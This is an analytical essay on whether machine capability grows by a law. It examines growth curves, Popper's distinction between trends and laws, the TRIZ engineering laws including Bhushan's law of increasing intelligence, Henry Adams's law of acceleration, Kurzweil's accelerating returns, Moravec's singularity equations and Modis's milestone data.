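# Is there a law of increasing intelligence in technical systems? The proposals, the data and the limits of extrapolation

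## What a law of growing machine capability would have to say

A law of growing machine capability would be a general rule for how much machines' capability increases over time, where capability means what a system can do, as shown by its performance on stated tasks. Several writers have proposed such a law. One, proposed in engineering in 2012, is the "law of increasing intelligence of technical systems", where a technical system is anything people build to perform a function, from a steam engine to an AI model. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed a "law of accelerating returns" for technology as a whole. More recently, many people have interpreted measurements of AI models as a new Moore's law. The original Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years.

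Few people doubt that machines can do far more than they could a century ago, or even a year ago, but they disagree about whether this growth follows a law. A law would justify forecasts that a record of past growth does not. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the disagreement over whether AI will transform society depends mostly on beliefs about how technology changes over the long run, and much less on technical facts about AI. They distinguish people who think the transformation is inevitable from people who think it is likely. For the second view they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made the expectation conditional on current trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) being feasible. Calling the transformation inevitable requires something like a law, while a trend and some reasons to expect it to last are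 enough to call the transformation likely.

### Three ways to grow

Most claims about growing capability assume one of three curves. Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time:

Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/T)

Q₀ is the quantity at the start and T is the doubling time. Each year the quantity grows by a factor of 2 raised to the power 12/T, with T in months. A doubling time of 7 months therefore multiplies it by about 3.3 a year, and one of 3.6 months by about 10. Researchers have reported both doubling times for the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Over five years, the slower rate multiplies the quantity by about 380 and the faster one by about 100,000, so a forecast of exponential growth is close to useless without a value for T.

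On an ordinary chart an exponential curve shoots upward and is hard to judge by eye. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000), it becomes a straight line. Taking logarithms of both sides shows why:

log Q(t) = log Q₀ + (log 2 / T) × t

Time now appears only once, multiplied by a constant, so the equation describes a straight line. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper.

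Logistic growth, the S-curve, has a ceiling:

Q(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, m is the midpoint at which the quantity reaches half of K, r is the growth rate at the start, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Ecologists use this curve for a population whose food and space are limited. Long before the midpoint, the term containing e is so large that the 1 beside it can be dropped, which leaves K × e^(r(t − m)), or plain exponential growth. The logistic curve lies below this exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. It is 1% lower at 1% of the ceiling, 10% lower at 10%, and 50% lower at the midpoint.

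The table compares an exponential curve with a logistic curve that starts at the same value and with almost the same growth rate but has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Doubling times elapsed | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 |

Suppose an exponential and a logistic curve both start at 1 and grow at the same initial rate, but the logistic curve levels off at 1,000. For the first six doublings of the exponential, a 10% measurement error would hide the difference between them. Eight doublings later, the exponential is seventeen times higher. Someone with only the early data could not tell which curve they were on, or whether the ceiling was 1,000 or a million. A straight line on a logarithmic chart is therefore rather weak evidence about the level at which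 growth will stop, even though it is good evidence about past growth.

Hyperbolic growth goes the other way, with a percentage rate that itself keeps rising:

Q(t) = C / (D − t)

C is a constant and D is a date. The quantity doubles each time the time left until D halves. If D is 32 years away, the first doubling takes 16 years, the next takes 8, then 4, then 2, and at D the formula gives infinity. On a logarithmic scale the curve bends upward. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve very close to this one to estimates of world population over two thousand years. Their formula reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion. Population growth peaked in 1968 at 2.1% a year and has since fallen by about half.

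### Why Popper denied that a trend is a law

Von Foerster's curve matched a very long record, but the formula required the growth rate to keep rising, and within a decade of its publication the rate had begun to fall. *The Poverty of Historicism* by the philosopher of science Karl Popper, published as articles in the 1940s and as a book in 1957, had already explained in general terms how this can happen. Popper was criticising historicism, the belief that history unfolds by fixed laws towards a fixed end. Marxism was his main example, but he also traced historicism partly to "the intuitive observation of trends such as technical progress", in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*.

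For Popper, a law holds wherever its conditions are met, while a trend is a historical fact about some quantity that rose in a particular place and period. His example, reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, is a thread that snaps. To explain the break, we need both a law (every thread of this structure breaks under more than one pound) and what Popper called initial conditions (this is such a thread, and somebody hung two pounds on it). A trend also depends on initial conditions and lasts only as long as they do. Marx had observed that the means of production accumulate, and Popper replied that nobody should expect this to continue in a population that is shrinking fast. He thought the mistake was to believe in "absolute trends", which would continue whatever the conditions, and his remedy was to try hard to imagine the circumstances in which a favourite trend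 would disappear.

Astronomers do make unconditional predictions, such as the timing of eclipses to the minute, centuries ahead. Popper argued that they can do this because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, so the relevant conditions stay the same. He thought that such systems were rare in nature and that modern society was plainly not one of them. It is hard to see how the industries that build machines could be an exception.

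Two more of Popper's arguments bear directly on technology. The first is that a proposed law must be tested on new instances, and history, which runs only once, supplies none. He wrote that even the most careful study of one caterpillar would not help anyone foresee the butterfly. Farnam Street applies this point to a supposed "Law of Increasing Technological Complexity", for which confirming examples are easy to find but a possible refutation is hard to describe. The second is that nobody can predict by scientific means what they will only discover later, because predicting the discovery would mean making it. Human history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, so Popper concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. Machine capability surely depends on new knowledge even more than history in general does.

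### What a trend can still support

Popper did not deny that trends exist or that they are useful to know about. He also allowed that laws and conditions can explain a trend. Someone who can state the conditions that keep a quantity growing can therefore predict that it will keep growing for as long as those conditions last. Popper regarded conditional predictions of this kind as typical of science.

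Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, a study of Marxism-Leninism that draws on Popper, distinguishes lucky guesses, forecasts and predictions. A lucky guess has no evidence behind it. A forecast extends a trend on the assumption that conditions stay as they are, as when a demographer projects next decade's population from today's birth and death rates. A prediction follows logically from a law together with known conditions. All three can be equally accurate, but a prediction that comes true supports the law behind it, while a forecast that comes true shows only that the trend lasted a bit longer. Forecasts also become less accurate over longer periods, because forecasters rarely know all the conditions a trend depends on, and the ones they neglect have more time to change.

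The Russian philosopher Rozov (1997), in *In memory of Sir Karl Raimund Popper*, took this reply further. He accepted that trends explain nothing by themselves, but he thought that laws of limited range could explain them. Popper had objected that a law confined to one period breaks a basic rule of science, that laws hold without limit. Rozov answered that scientists use limited laws all the time. Light, for example, spreads differently in a crystal, a liquid and a gas, and a different rule applies once ice melts. He thought investigators must find the limits within which a trend and its laws operate. His example is air pollution in Tokyo, which grew alarmingly fast until the city raised the penalties on polluters year after year and invested in cleaner technology, after which it fell. The case is consistent with both views, because the trend ended when its conditions changed, and anyone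 who understood those conditions could have said roughly what would reverse it.

Rozov accepts Popper's premise that nobody can foresee discoveries. A forecaster therefore has to assume that no discovery will push events outside the forecast's limits, or else widen the range and accept less precision. This seems right. Popper's argument rules out knowing the content of a future invention, but a growth curve predicts only an amount of capability, whichever invention supplies it. Capability might grow regularly even if the inventions behind it are a surprise, much as an insurer can estimate next year's fires without knowing which houses will burn. Popper's logic does not settle whether machine capability does grow regularly, so that has to be tested against data.

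The conditional reply is weak if its conditions are vague, because defenders of the law can then blame any failed prediction on some other change. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a version of this problem against Popper, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the law or in the extra assumptions used to apply it to the case, and the failure alone does not show which. The practical remedy is to write the conditions down before the result is known.

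One of those conditions may be belief in the forecast itself. Predicting an eclipse does not affect whether it happens, but Jordan notes that a prediction about society can cause its own fulfillment by changing how people act. Fisher and Severini describe a mechanism of this sort for AI, in which the belief that transformative systems are coming creates pressure to build them first. Growth may likewise continue partly because investors expect it to.

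### Six requirements

These arguments yield six things to ask of any claim that machine capability grows by a law.

1. It needs a defined quantity, with a procedure for measuring it. "Intelligence" and "progress" do not qualify until somebody attaches a measurement to them. A claim about doubling asks for more, because the scale has to support ratios. Rozov sorts scales by how much they fix. Some fix only the order of things, and others, such as temperature, fix the differences between them as well. Neither gives a meaning to "twice as much": 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

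2. It needs a stated curve, with numbers in it. The Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin held that Marxism could foresee the direction of social change but not its speed. Jordan observes that from a maxim such as "the productive forces must progressively improve" nobody can deduce any particular prediction. A bare statement that machines improve would have the same trouble.

3. It needs a stated scope: which systems, which tasks, over what period. On Rozov's argument a narrow scope is no disgrace. The damage comes when the scope shifts after the fact, so that machines which keep to the curve count as instances and the others do not.

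4. It needs success on data that played no part in the fit. Almost any smooth record will match some formula, and even pure chance can produce what looks like a trend. The economist Watkins shows this with a quantity that is just the running total of random disturbances, like the temperature of a body that gains and loses heat at random. Plotted over time, it rises or falls for long stretches although there may be no long-term trend in it at all. Further points from the same stretch would not expose the illusion. Later data might, provided that whoever proposed the curve fixed it beforehand. Picking out examples that fit, which Rozov complains of in Oswald Spengler and Arnold Toynbee, is no test.

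5. It needs agreement between independent measures. Philosophers call this consilience, the convergence of evidence from separate sources. If two groups build tests from different tasks and find the same pattern of growth, the pattern probably belongs to the machines. If only one test shows it, it may belong to the test. Two measures that share most of their tasks count for little more than one.

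6. It needs an account of the conditions that sustain the growth, such as money, materials, energy or a supply of new ideas, and of what would happen if one of them ran short. This is what turns a forecast into a conditional prediction. It also helps with the problem of the early S-curve, because a ceiling that is invisible in the data may be quite visible in the supply of something the growth depends on.

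## The engineering proposal: a law drawn from the history of inventions

The "law of increasing intelligence of technical systems" comes from TRIZ, a Soviet school of engineering whose name is the Russian acronym for the Theory of Inventive Problem Solving. Genrich Altshuller, a naval officer and inventor, began work on TRIZ in the late 1940s. He believed that inventors in unrelated industries solved the same kinds of problem in the same few ways, and that an engineer who knew those ways could skip a lot of trial and error. He studied thousands of patents and their Soviet equivalent, inventors' certificates, to find them.

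### From patents to laws

Altshuller focused on high-level inventions, above all those that removed a conflict between two requirements, such as a part that had to be both strong and light. He then looked for the moves that kept removing such conflicts. *Patterns of Evolution* (2006), by Boris Zlotin and Alla Zusman, who both worked with Altshuller in the 1980s, describes how this work led to a set of laws. The list of moves grew from seven in 1964 to 40 in the early 1970s. Engineers who used it found that some moves led to fairly ordinary solutions, but others, such as making a rigid part adjustable, worked in one field after another. These more useful moves turned out to be changes that many products had gone through over their history. In 1975 Altshuller circulated a seven-page manuscript on these recurring changes, and in 1979 he published them in a book as eight laws, sorted into three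 groups with names borrowed from mechanics.

| Group | Law | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Statics: what a new system needs in order to work | Completeness | It has an engine, a transmission, a working tool and a control unit |
| | Energy conductivity | Energy can pass through all its parts |
| | Harmonised rhythms | The parts work in time with one another |
| Kinematics: how systems develop, whatever the technology | Increasing ideality | Benefits grow relative to cost and harm |
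| | Uneven development | Some parts improve faster than others, which creates new conflicts |
| | Transition to a super-system | A system with no room left to improve becomes part of a larger one |
| Dynamics: how systems develop under present-day technical conditions | Macro to micro | The working parts act on a smaller and smaller scale |
| | Substance-field involvement | Materials and physical fields interact more, and electromagnetic fields replace mechanical ones |

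The textbook *Laws of Engineering System Evolution* matches the groups of laws to the stages of an S-curve. Statics applies when a system first appears, kinematics as it grows, and dynamics at the end, when a new system replaces it. Zlotin, who began teaching the laws in 1975, found the grouping more confusing than useful.

The laws of statics are conditions a machine must meet to run, whereas a law of development describes a direction of growth. The Russian TRIZ specialist B. I. Goldovsky emphasizes this difference in *О некоторых особенностях механизма действия законов развития технических систем*, a paper on how the laws of technical development operate. A machine that breaks a law of statics fails at once, but a manufacturer who ignores a supposed law of development may suffer no immediate penalty. Goldovsky also points out that whole classes of devices hardly change over time. A law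 of increasing intelligence would be a law of development, and therefore weaker than a law of statics.

Increasing ideality is the best known of the eight. TRIZ specialists write it as a ratio:

Ideality = benefits / (cost + harm)

If cost and harm fall to zero, the ratio becomes infinite. Altshuller described the ideal system as a function performed without any system. *Two Patterns of Evolution for Technological Systems* (Yang and Zhang, 2009) illustrates this with a Soviet lunar probe whose lamps kept cracking in tests. The programme's leader asked what the glass bulb was for. It kept a vacuum around the filament, and the lamps didn't need it on the Moon, where there is already a vacuum.

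The ratio is closer to a way of thinking about design than to the measurement a law of growth requires. Yang and Zhang warn against using it to compare a television with a refrigerator, because benefit and harm mean different things for each. Even to compare televisions, somebody would have to decide how much picture quality makes up for an extra kilogram. Goldovsky also doubts that this kind of efficiency decides which designs succeed. Crocodiles do more with a given amount of energy than mammals of similar weight, because they take heat from the air, yet mammals have been more successful.

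### The laws closest to intelligence

Three ideas in TRIZ come close to a claim about intelligence. One is the control unit in the law of completeness. Altshuller added the corollary that a system is controllable only if at least one of its parts is controllable. Someone has to control the system, and with a hand tool that is the person holding it.

Growing controllability was originally part of the law of substance-field involvement. A substance-field model describes a technical problem as materials that act on one another through a field, which may be mechanical, thermal or magnetic. A magnetic field is easier to adjust than a system of levers, so a shift towards such fields also brings finer control. According to the International TRIZ Association (MATRIZ), specialists such as Vladimir Petrov began in the early 1980s to treat controllability as a separate line of development.

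The *Law of Elimination of Human Involvement* (2007), by Victor Fey, another TRIZ specialist, states that technical systems develop so that functions pass from people to machines. Zlotin and Zusman had included a similar pattern in their list from about 1985. Fey's law is easier to check than claims about intelligence, because somebody could list the tasks in a particular job and count how many a person still performs. It also covers many changes that have little to do with intelligence, such as a crane taking over lifting or a washing machine taking over scrubbing.

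### Bhushan's eras and stages

By 2006 Zlotin and Zusman were listing a general increase in the "intelligence" of man-made systems among their trends. In 2012 Navneet Bhushan, the founder of an innovation consultancy in Bangalore, made this trend a separate law, which he called the tenth law of TRIZ. Altshuller's list of eight laws had by then gained a ninth, on growing flexibility.

In *Law of Increasing Intelligence of Technical Systems*, Bhushan begins by arguing that the older theory leaves out information. Altshuller's followers took the car as their model of a technical system and described systems in terms of matter and energy. Bhushan treats space-time and energy-matter as two fundamentals of the universe and adds information as a third, because it organises matter and energy in space and time. The fourth is mind, by which he means thought and consciousness.

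Bhushan then divides history into eras according to which fundamental people build into their machines. In the machine era, a system exists to perform a physical function, and the ideal system performs it without cost or harm. In the information era, a system has to process information before it acts, partly to choose which function to perform, and the ideal is perfect information. In the coming era of mind, systems will work with ideas, and the ideal system will produce perfect ideas when people need them or even earlier. He thinks people have a single collective motive throughout, which is to make each technical system as much like a human being as they can.

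Within these eras, machines pass through five stages. Dumb systems respond to inputs and perform specific functions. Guided and smart systems belong to the information era. Brilliant systems are now emerging, and genius systems, which can invent, will follow. Bhushan, citing Kurzweil, predicts that technical systems will be more intelligent than living things by 2050. In a sequel, *Inventing in an Expanding Frontier of Ignorance* (2016), he adds six "lines" along which intelligence grows: sensing, processing, learning, choosing, forming concepts, and dealing with uncertainty, randomness and vagueness. He also says this intelligence need not be conscious.

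### A thermostat goes through the stages

Home heating is a good test of the scheme. With a coal stove, a person feels cold, gets up and opens the damper. The stove only burns faster in response, so it counts as a dumb system. A simple thermostat detects the cold automatically, using a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools and closes a switch. A clock thermostat adds a timetable, and a learning thermostat works out the timetable from when the occupants turn the heat up and down. A predictive controller combines the weather forecast and the price of electricity with a model of how fast the house loses heat, and it may warm the rooms in the afternoon because the night will be cold and power will be expensive. A genius system would presumably generate new ideas, and might recommend insulating the roof.

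Fey's law describes the direction of these changes fairly well. At each step the machine takes over a decision that a person used to make, as the law predicts, and it uses more information than before. An engineer with only the metal strip could have guessed several of the later steps by asking what the occupants still had to do for themselves.

Bhushan's stages are hard to apply to actual devices. The metal-strip thermostat responds to an input and performs a specific function, which makes it dumb by his definition. But it also steers towards a target and corrects its own errors, much as a guided missile does, so it could also count as a guided system. Bhushan does not define the middle stages precisely enough to settle this. He also describes brilliant systems both as a product of the information era and as the stage that comes after it.

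The learning thermostat and the predictive controller are even harder to compare. The learning thermostat adapts to its owners but does little forecasting. The predictive controller forecasts but need not learn anything, because an engineer can write its model of the house by hand. The learning thermostat ranks higher on the learning line and the predictive controller on the processing line, and Bhushan gives no rule for combining the six lines. If the forecasting happens on a distant server, the box on the wall may be simpler than the one it replaced, and whether the heating has become more intelligent depends on whether we count the server as part of the system. Shops also still sell the metal-strip version, so it is unclear whether the law concerns the best thermostat on the market, the average one or the one most people own.

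### What the proposal leaves out

Bhushan fairly describes his text as an "initial concept paper". It contains no unit of intelligence, rate of growth or dataset. It doesn't even include a sample of patents, which is odd for a proposed addition to a theory that Altshuller built on patents. Bhushan puts the law's five stages in a rough order but doesn't specify how far apart they are or how long each lasts, so the law, like Bukharin's Marxism, gives the direction of change but not its speed.

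The prediction for 2050 therefore cannot come from the law. To predict when machines will overtake biological intelligence, a forecaster must measure both on the same scale and know how fast at least one of them is changing. Bhushan took the date from Kurzweil, and in 2016 he changed it to 2045–2055 without any new measurement. He also seems to have had doubts about prediction in general, which are hard to reconcile with attaching a date to his law. Six days after he posted the law on his blog, he wrote in *Intelligence of Machines* (2012) that there is an inherent limit to how predictable evolution is, and that whether machines will out-compete people is not necessarily under our control.

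### Can patents support a law of development?

A better version of the proposal might use the patent record as Altshuller did. MATRIZ's *Trends of engineering systems evolution (TESE)* describes the current TRIZ trends as "statistically proven or empirically derived". The second standard is weaker, since a pattern derived from some examples still has to be tested on others.

Patents are also a skewed sample of technology because they can record an addition, such as a sensor in a kettle, but not a decision to leave a product unchanged. Zlotin and Zusman stopped using patents as their main source around 1985, partly because many patented inventions never reach production and companies file some patents only to mislead competitors. They turned to the history of technology and, to their credit, dropped Altshuller's laws of completeness and energy conductivity, in part because they had found cases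 that contradicted them. But some of the patterns they kept would be very hard to contradict. Almost any product history will fit the claims that systems become more complex and then simpler, and that their parts develop by "matching and mismatching".

In 2006 researchers tested Altshuller's eight laws on 68 US patents from 1963 to 1999 that later patents in a wide range of fields had cited. They compared each invention with what existed before it, and asked whether each law could have led to the invention and whether the invention contradicted the law. Every law had supporting examples, and only three patents contradicted any law. This is encouraging for TRIZ, but "could have led to" is a generous standard, and a set of opposite laws might also have done well. The test did not cover increasing intelligence, which was not among the eight laws.

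Darrell Mann's *2006-2008 Patent Research Findings* (2009) used a stricter method to test a different TRIZ tool, Altshuller's contradiction matrix. This is a table in which an engineer looks up what they want to improve and what gets worse as a result, and finds a few of the 40 moves to try. Mann took 100 patents granted on one day in July 2008 and worked out which move each inventor had used before looking up the problem in the matrix. The original matrix recommended that move in 18% of cases, and a 2003 update that Mann co-wrote recommended it in 96%.

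The update beat the original on new data, patents that appeared after both, but the test has two weaknesses. First, the new matrix can offer longer lists. In Mann's worked example, a camera that warns of blur, it lists eight moves and the old one lists three, so by luck alone the new matrix would be right 20% of the time and the old one about 8%. Second, a person has to decide what each inventor did. Mann admits that analysts may bias this judgement towards the expected answer, and suggests that colleagues check one another's work.

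Mann's results over several years may be more informative. Across his wider sample, the original matrix's score fell from 27% in 2005 to 21% in 2008, and the updated matrix's score fell from 95% to 91%. He attributes this mainly to the growing number of nanometre-scale inventions, whose inventors use different moves. Rules drawn from one generation of inventions fitted the next less well, roughly as Popper would have expected of a trend whose conditions had changed.

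Researchers could put a law of increasing intelligence to a harder test than any of these. They would choose some product lines in advance, remove the dates from the designs, and ask engineers to rank them by how much each machine senses and decides for itself. If the law is right, the rankings should roughly match the order in which the designs appeared, even in ordinary product lines that weren't chosen to support the law.

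### A direction without a rate

Defenders of TRIZ can reply that all this asks too much of the laws. The WUMM Project, a group of web pages on TRIZ theory, treats them as at least best practices drawn from long engineering experience, which an engineer could ignore but would be unwise to. Altshuller wanted a pattern that would help engineers create the next version of a product as well as predict it. Someone designing a thermostat does not need to know how fast thermostats are improving. A list of ways similar machines have developed is useful even if half of its suggestions fail, because the designer can test each one before building it.

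Goldovsky describes a case in which the suggestion failed. A rescue submersible had a cylindrical shaft sticking out below its keel, with a long streamlined fairing behind it, and the sonar engineers wanted the fairing's space for an antenna. The designers replaced the fairing with small wings that smoothed the flow and cut drag by 20%, but only when the water came from straight ahead. Under TRIZ, the obvious next step was to make the wings turn with the current. The designers worked this out in detail and found it feasible but complicated, and too fragile for a part that might hit things on the seabed. They put the antenna in front of the shaft instead and kept the old fairing.

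The designers rejected the more controllable design, so the law was wrong as a forecast for that submersible. It did little harm as advice, because it only gave them another option to consider. Goldovsky concludes that such laws describe what technology in general could become, while local conditions determine what happens to any particular machine.

Zlotin and Zusman concede that the TRIZ patterns describe what happens and how, but lack the "why". A partial explanation for Fey's law is that a manufacturer gains by handing another decision to the machine when human attention is expensive, sensors and computing are cheap, and buyers can choose between competing products. The gain may disappear where a failure would be costly or repairs are difficult, as on the underside of a submersible. Adding these conditions turns the law into a conditional prediction about who makes which decisions. An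 engineer can use that prediction without a growth rate, but estimating the year when machines will overtake people still requires one.

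## Accelerating returns: laws covering all of technological history

Bhushan took his date for machines overtaking people from Ray Kurzweil, whose law of accelerating returns does include rates, equations and years. The American historian Henry Adams had tried to formulate a similar law a century earlier, with less data and a heavier reliance on square roots.

### Henry Adams and the year 1921

In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, Adams used coal to measure social progress. He estimated that the useful power people got from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase. Each ton yielded three to four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840, so tonnage need only have grown 16 to 21 times, doubling every 14 or 15 years.

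Adams offered ocean steamers as a check. A traveller in 1905 could cross the Atlantic on a 30,000-horsepower steamer. Adams halved that figure for each decade back to 1835 and got 234 horsepower. The arithmetic is right, but he never compared the result with a real ship of 1835, so the calculation is not a real check. He had no statistics for the eighteenth century, for which he suggested a doubling time of 50 years, or perhaps 25, and wrote that "the period matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted."

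He concluded that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. If useful power had doubled every ten years, it would have grown about a thousandfold over the twentieth century. But world energy use grew only roughly tenfold, and even with generous allowances for better engines and power stations, useful power grew far less than a thousandfold.

Adams went further in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay he wrote in 1909 and his brother Brooks published posthumously in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). He divided human thought into phases, as chemists do with a substance that can be ice, water or steam. A religious phase lasted until about 1600 and a mechanical phase until 1900. An electric phase would follow, and then an "ethereal" one of pure mathematics and metaphysics. He assumed that thought in each phase moves at the square of its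 previous speed, so each phase lasts the square root of the time the previous one took. By this calculation, thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921."

His sums are correct to within rounding, but the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Adams counted in years. Had he counted in centuries, the same rule would have given a very different answer:

| Phase | Counting in years | Counting in centuries |
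|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, from 1600 | 300 years, to 1900 | 3 centuries, to 1900 |
| Electric | √300 ≈ 17.3 years, to 1917 | √3 ≈ 1.73 centuries, to 2073 |
| Ethereal | √17.3 ≈ 4.2 years, to 1921 | √1.73 ≈ 1.32 centuries, to 2205 |

The series also has no last phase. Further square roots give phases of about 2 years, then 1.4, then 1.2, with the length approaching one year. Adams stopped after the ethereal phase.

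Adams also considered that the mechanical phase might last until 2000, which would move the end to about 2025. Fisher and Severini give that year when they place him among the forerunners of Kurzweil. Both dates have passed. Physicists gave up the ether instead of learning to think in it, and they developed quantum mechanics a few years after 1921. Adams wrote that if one arrangement of the numbers failed to fit the facts, the physicist should try another.

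### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technological progress speeds up through feedback. Engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, as chip designers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in it, which speeds up its progress further.

Any single method still follows an S-curve and eventually stops improving. Kurzweil calls such a method a paradigm, and his main example is improving computers by shrinking the transistors on a chip. When one paradigm nears its limit, another takes over. He counts five in computing, from the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits, with the computing speed available for $1,000 rising throughout.

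If each technology has a ceiling 100 times higher than the last one and replaces it after 20 years, the combined curve grows by about 26% a year on average, although no single technology sustains that rate. If one replacement takes 40 years, growth over that period falls to about 12% a year. Kurzweil's smooth exponential therefore depends on successors arriving on schedule. He points out that this has happened four times in computing, which is reasonable evidence of a trend but does not guarantee a fifth replacement.

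Critics usually object that exponential growth ends when it exhausts its resources, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat. Kurzweil replies that technology draws on its own accumulated order and on human ingenuity in changing markets, and that the physical limits of computation will not matter for a century or more. This is a fair answer about physics, but it offers little evidence on whether the next invention will come when the old one stalls.

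Kurzweil applies the law to far more than computers, treating technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Fisher and Severini describe how he later extended the law back to the beginning of the universe and called the increase of order its purpose. Several critics consider this closer to religion than science.

He also claims that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He seems to have added up ten decades:

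10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460

This sum treats each decade as if progress moved throughout at the speed it reaches only at the decade's end. If the speed doubles smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800 years. The correction hardly matters, though, because nobody has defined a year of progress.

### From exponential growth to infinity

Computing speed is easier to define, and Kurzweil's equations are about that. V is the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Speed is proportional to knowledge, and faster computers add to knowledge faster:

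V = C₁W

dW/dt = C₂V

The Cs are constants, and dW/dt is the rate at which W grows. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C₁C₂W. Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, so it grows exponentially, and speed grows with it:

W = W₀ × e^(C₁C₂t)

This formula has a fixed doubling time. Kurzweil's data showed a shrinking one, from three years early in the twentieth century to about one year at its end. He therefore added N, the resources people devote to computation, which themselves grow exponentially:

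N = C₃ × e^(C₄t)

dW/dt = C₂NV = C₁C₂C₃ × e^(C₄t) × W

Now the percentage growth rate of knowledge rises exponentially too. The solution has an exponential inside the exponent, which is why Kurzweil calls it double-exponential growth:

W = A × exp(B × e^(C₄t))

A and B are constants, and exp(x) means e to the power x. The 2001 essay contains an error at this step. Its final formula simplifies to exp(kt²), whose growth rate rises by the same amount each year rather than by the same percentage. Kurzweil gave the correct solution in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

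To the machines of the twentieth century he fitted this curve, where S is calculations per second for $1,000:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

It gives one calculation every 28 hours in 1900, if we read that value correctly as 10⁻⁵ per second, and 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000. The doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2023.

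Even this curve never reaches infinity. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote down a version that does. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that improvements multiply one another. A program that needs half the steps, running on a chip with twice the gates, does four times the work. Speed then grows exponentially with knowledge, V = e^W. If human researchers add knowledge at a steady rate, the result is an ordinary exponential. If computers do all the research, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their speed:

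dW/dt = V = e^W

V = 1 / (D − t)

This is the same hyperbolic curve as von Foerster's, and it reaches infinity at the date D. Moravec thought the assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and searching through more knowledge takes more computation. But he found that weaker assumptions often led to infinity too.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, modelled growth as dx/dt = x^p, where the exponent p alone determines whether x becomes infinite in finite time. Starting from x = 1 at time 0, x reaches infinity at time 1 if p is 2, at time 10 if p is 1.1, and at time 100 if p is 1.01. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential and x remains finite at all times.

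Kurzweil worked through similar equations in his appendix and rejected infinite knowledge because matter and energy appear to be finite. He preferred dW/dt = W + W ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm, and explained the extra term as the benefit people get from belonging to a larger network. This again gives a double exponential. So whether the equations produce exponential growth, much faster growth or infinite knowledge depends on a small difference in how strongly existing knowledge helps to create more, and neither Kurzweil nor Moravec measured that difference.

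The exponent could also be below 1, which would make growth slower than exponential. Hal Finney suggested this in *Re: Hans Moravec*, a 1999 mailing-list exchange. He expected diminishing returns and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Another participant complained that such equations tried to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. Economists who model AI speeding up AI research now try to estimate the exponent from data.

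### A chart that begins with the Milky Way

Kurzweil's main evidence for history as a whole is a chart of milestones that plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. With both axes logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line, and the intervals shrink from billions of years to a few decades. One version uses 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. The physicist Theodore Modis compiled them and became one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics.

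Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, collected 302 dates from 13 lists, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and one from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all his milestones were equally important, so that

added complexity = constant / time to the next milestone

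Under this definition, complexity grows faster whenever the listed events come closer together, so its measured growth depends on which events are listed and when they happened.

The dates are unreliable. Modis grouped events into clusters and dated each cluster by its peak, which put the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs 54.6 million years ago instead of 66 million. Modis acknowledges in a later note that averaging makes some events look too recent. His 2002 list puts *Homo sapiens* 555,000 years ago and the taming of fire 325,000 years ago. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) reverses the order, with fire 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* 300,000 years ago.

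The selection of milestones is a bigger problem. Of the twelve lists by other people, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and its calendar format made the dates imprecise. Modis supplied the recent milestones himself. He also dated the milestones in a list that the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer had sent him without dates. In *The Singularity Myth* (2005), Modis reasonably accused Kurzweil of failing to define terms, verify data and estimate uncertainties, although much of the unverified data came from Modis himself.

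Modis fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the milestones. The gaps between milestones shrink by about half each time on the exponential, but on the logistic they shrink only until about 1990 and then widen. His statistical test favoured the logistic by 70% to 30%, a mild preference at best. The exponential put the next three milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, while the logistic put the next one around 2033. In a twenty-year update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reported that none of the exponential's three milestones had appeared.

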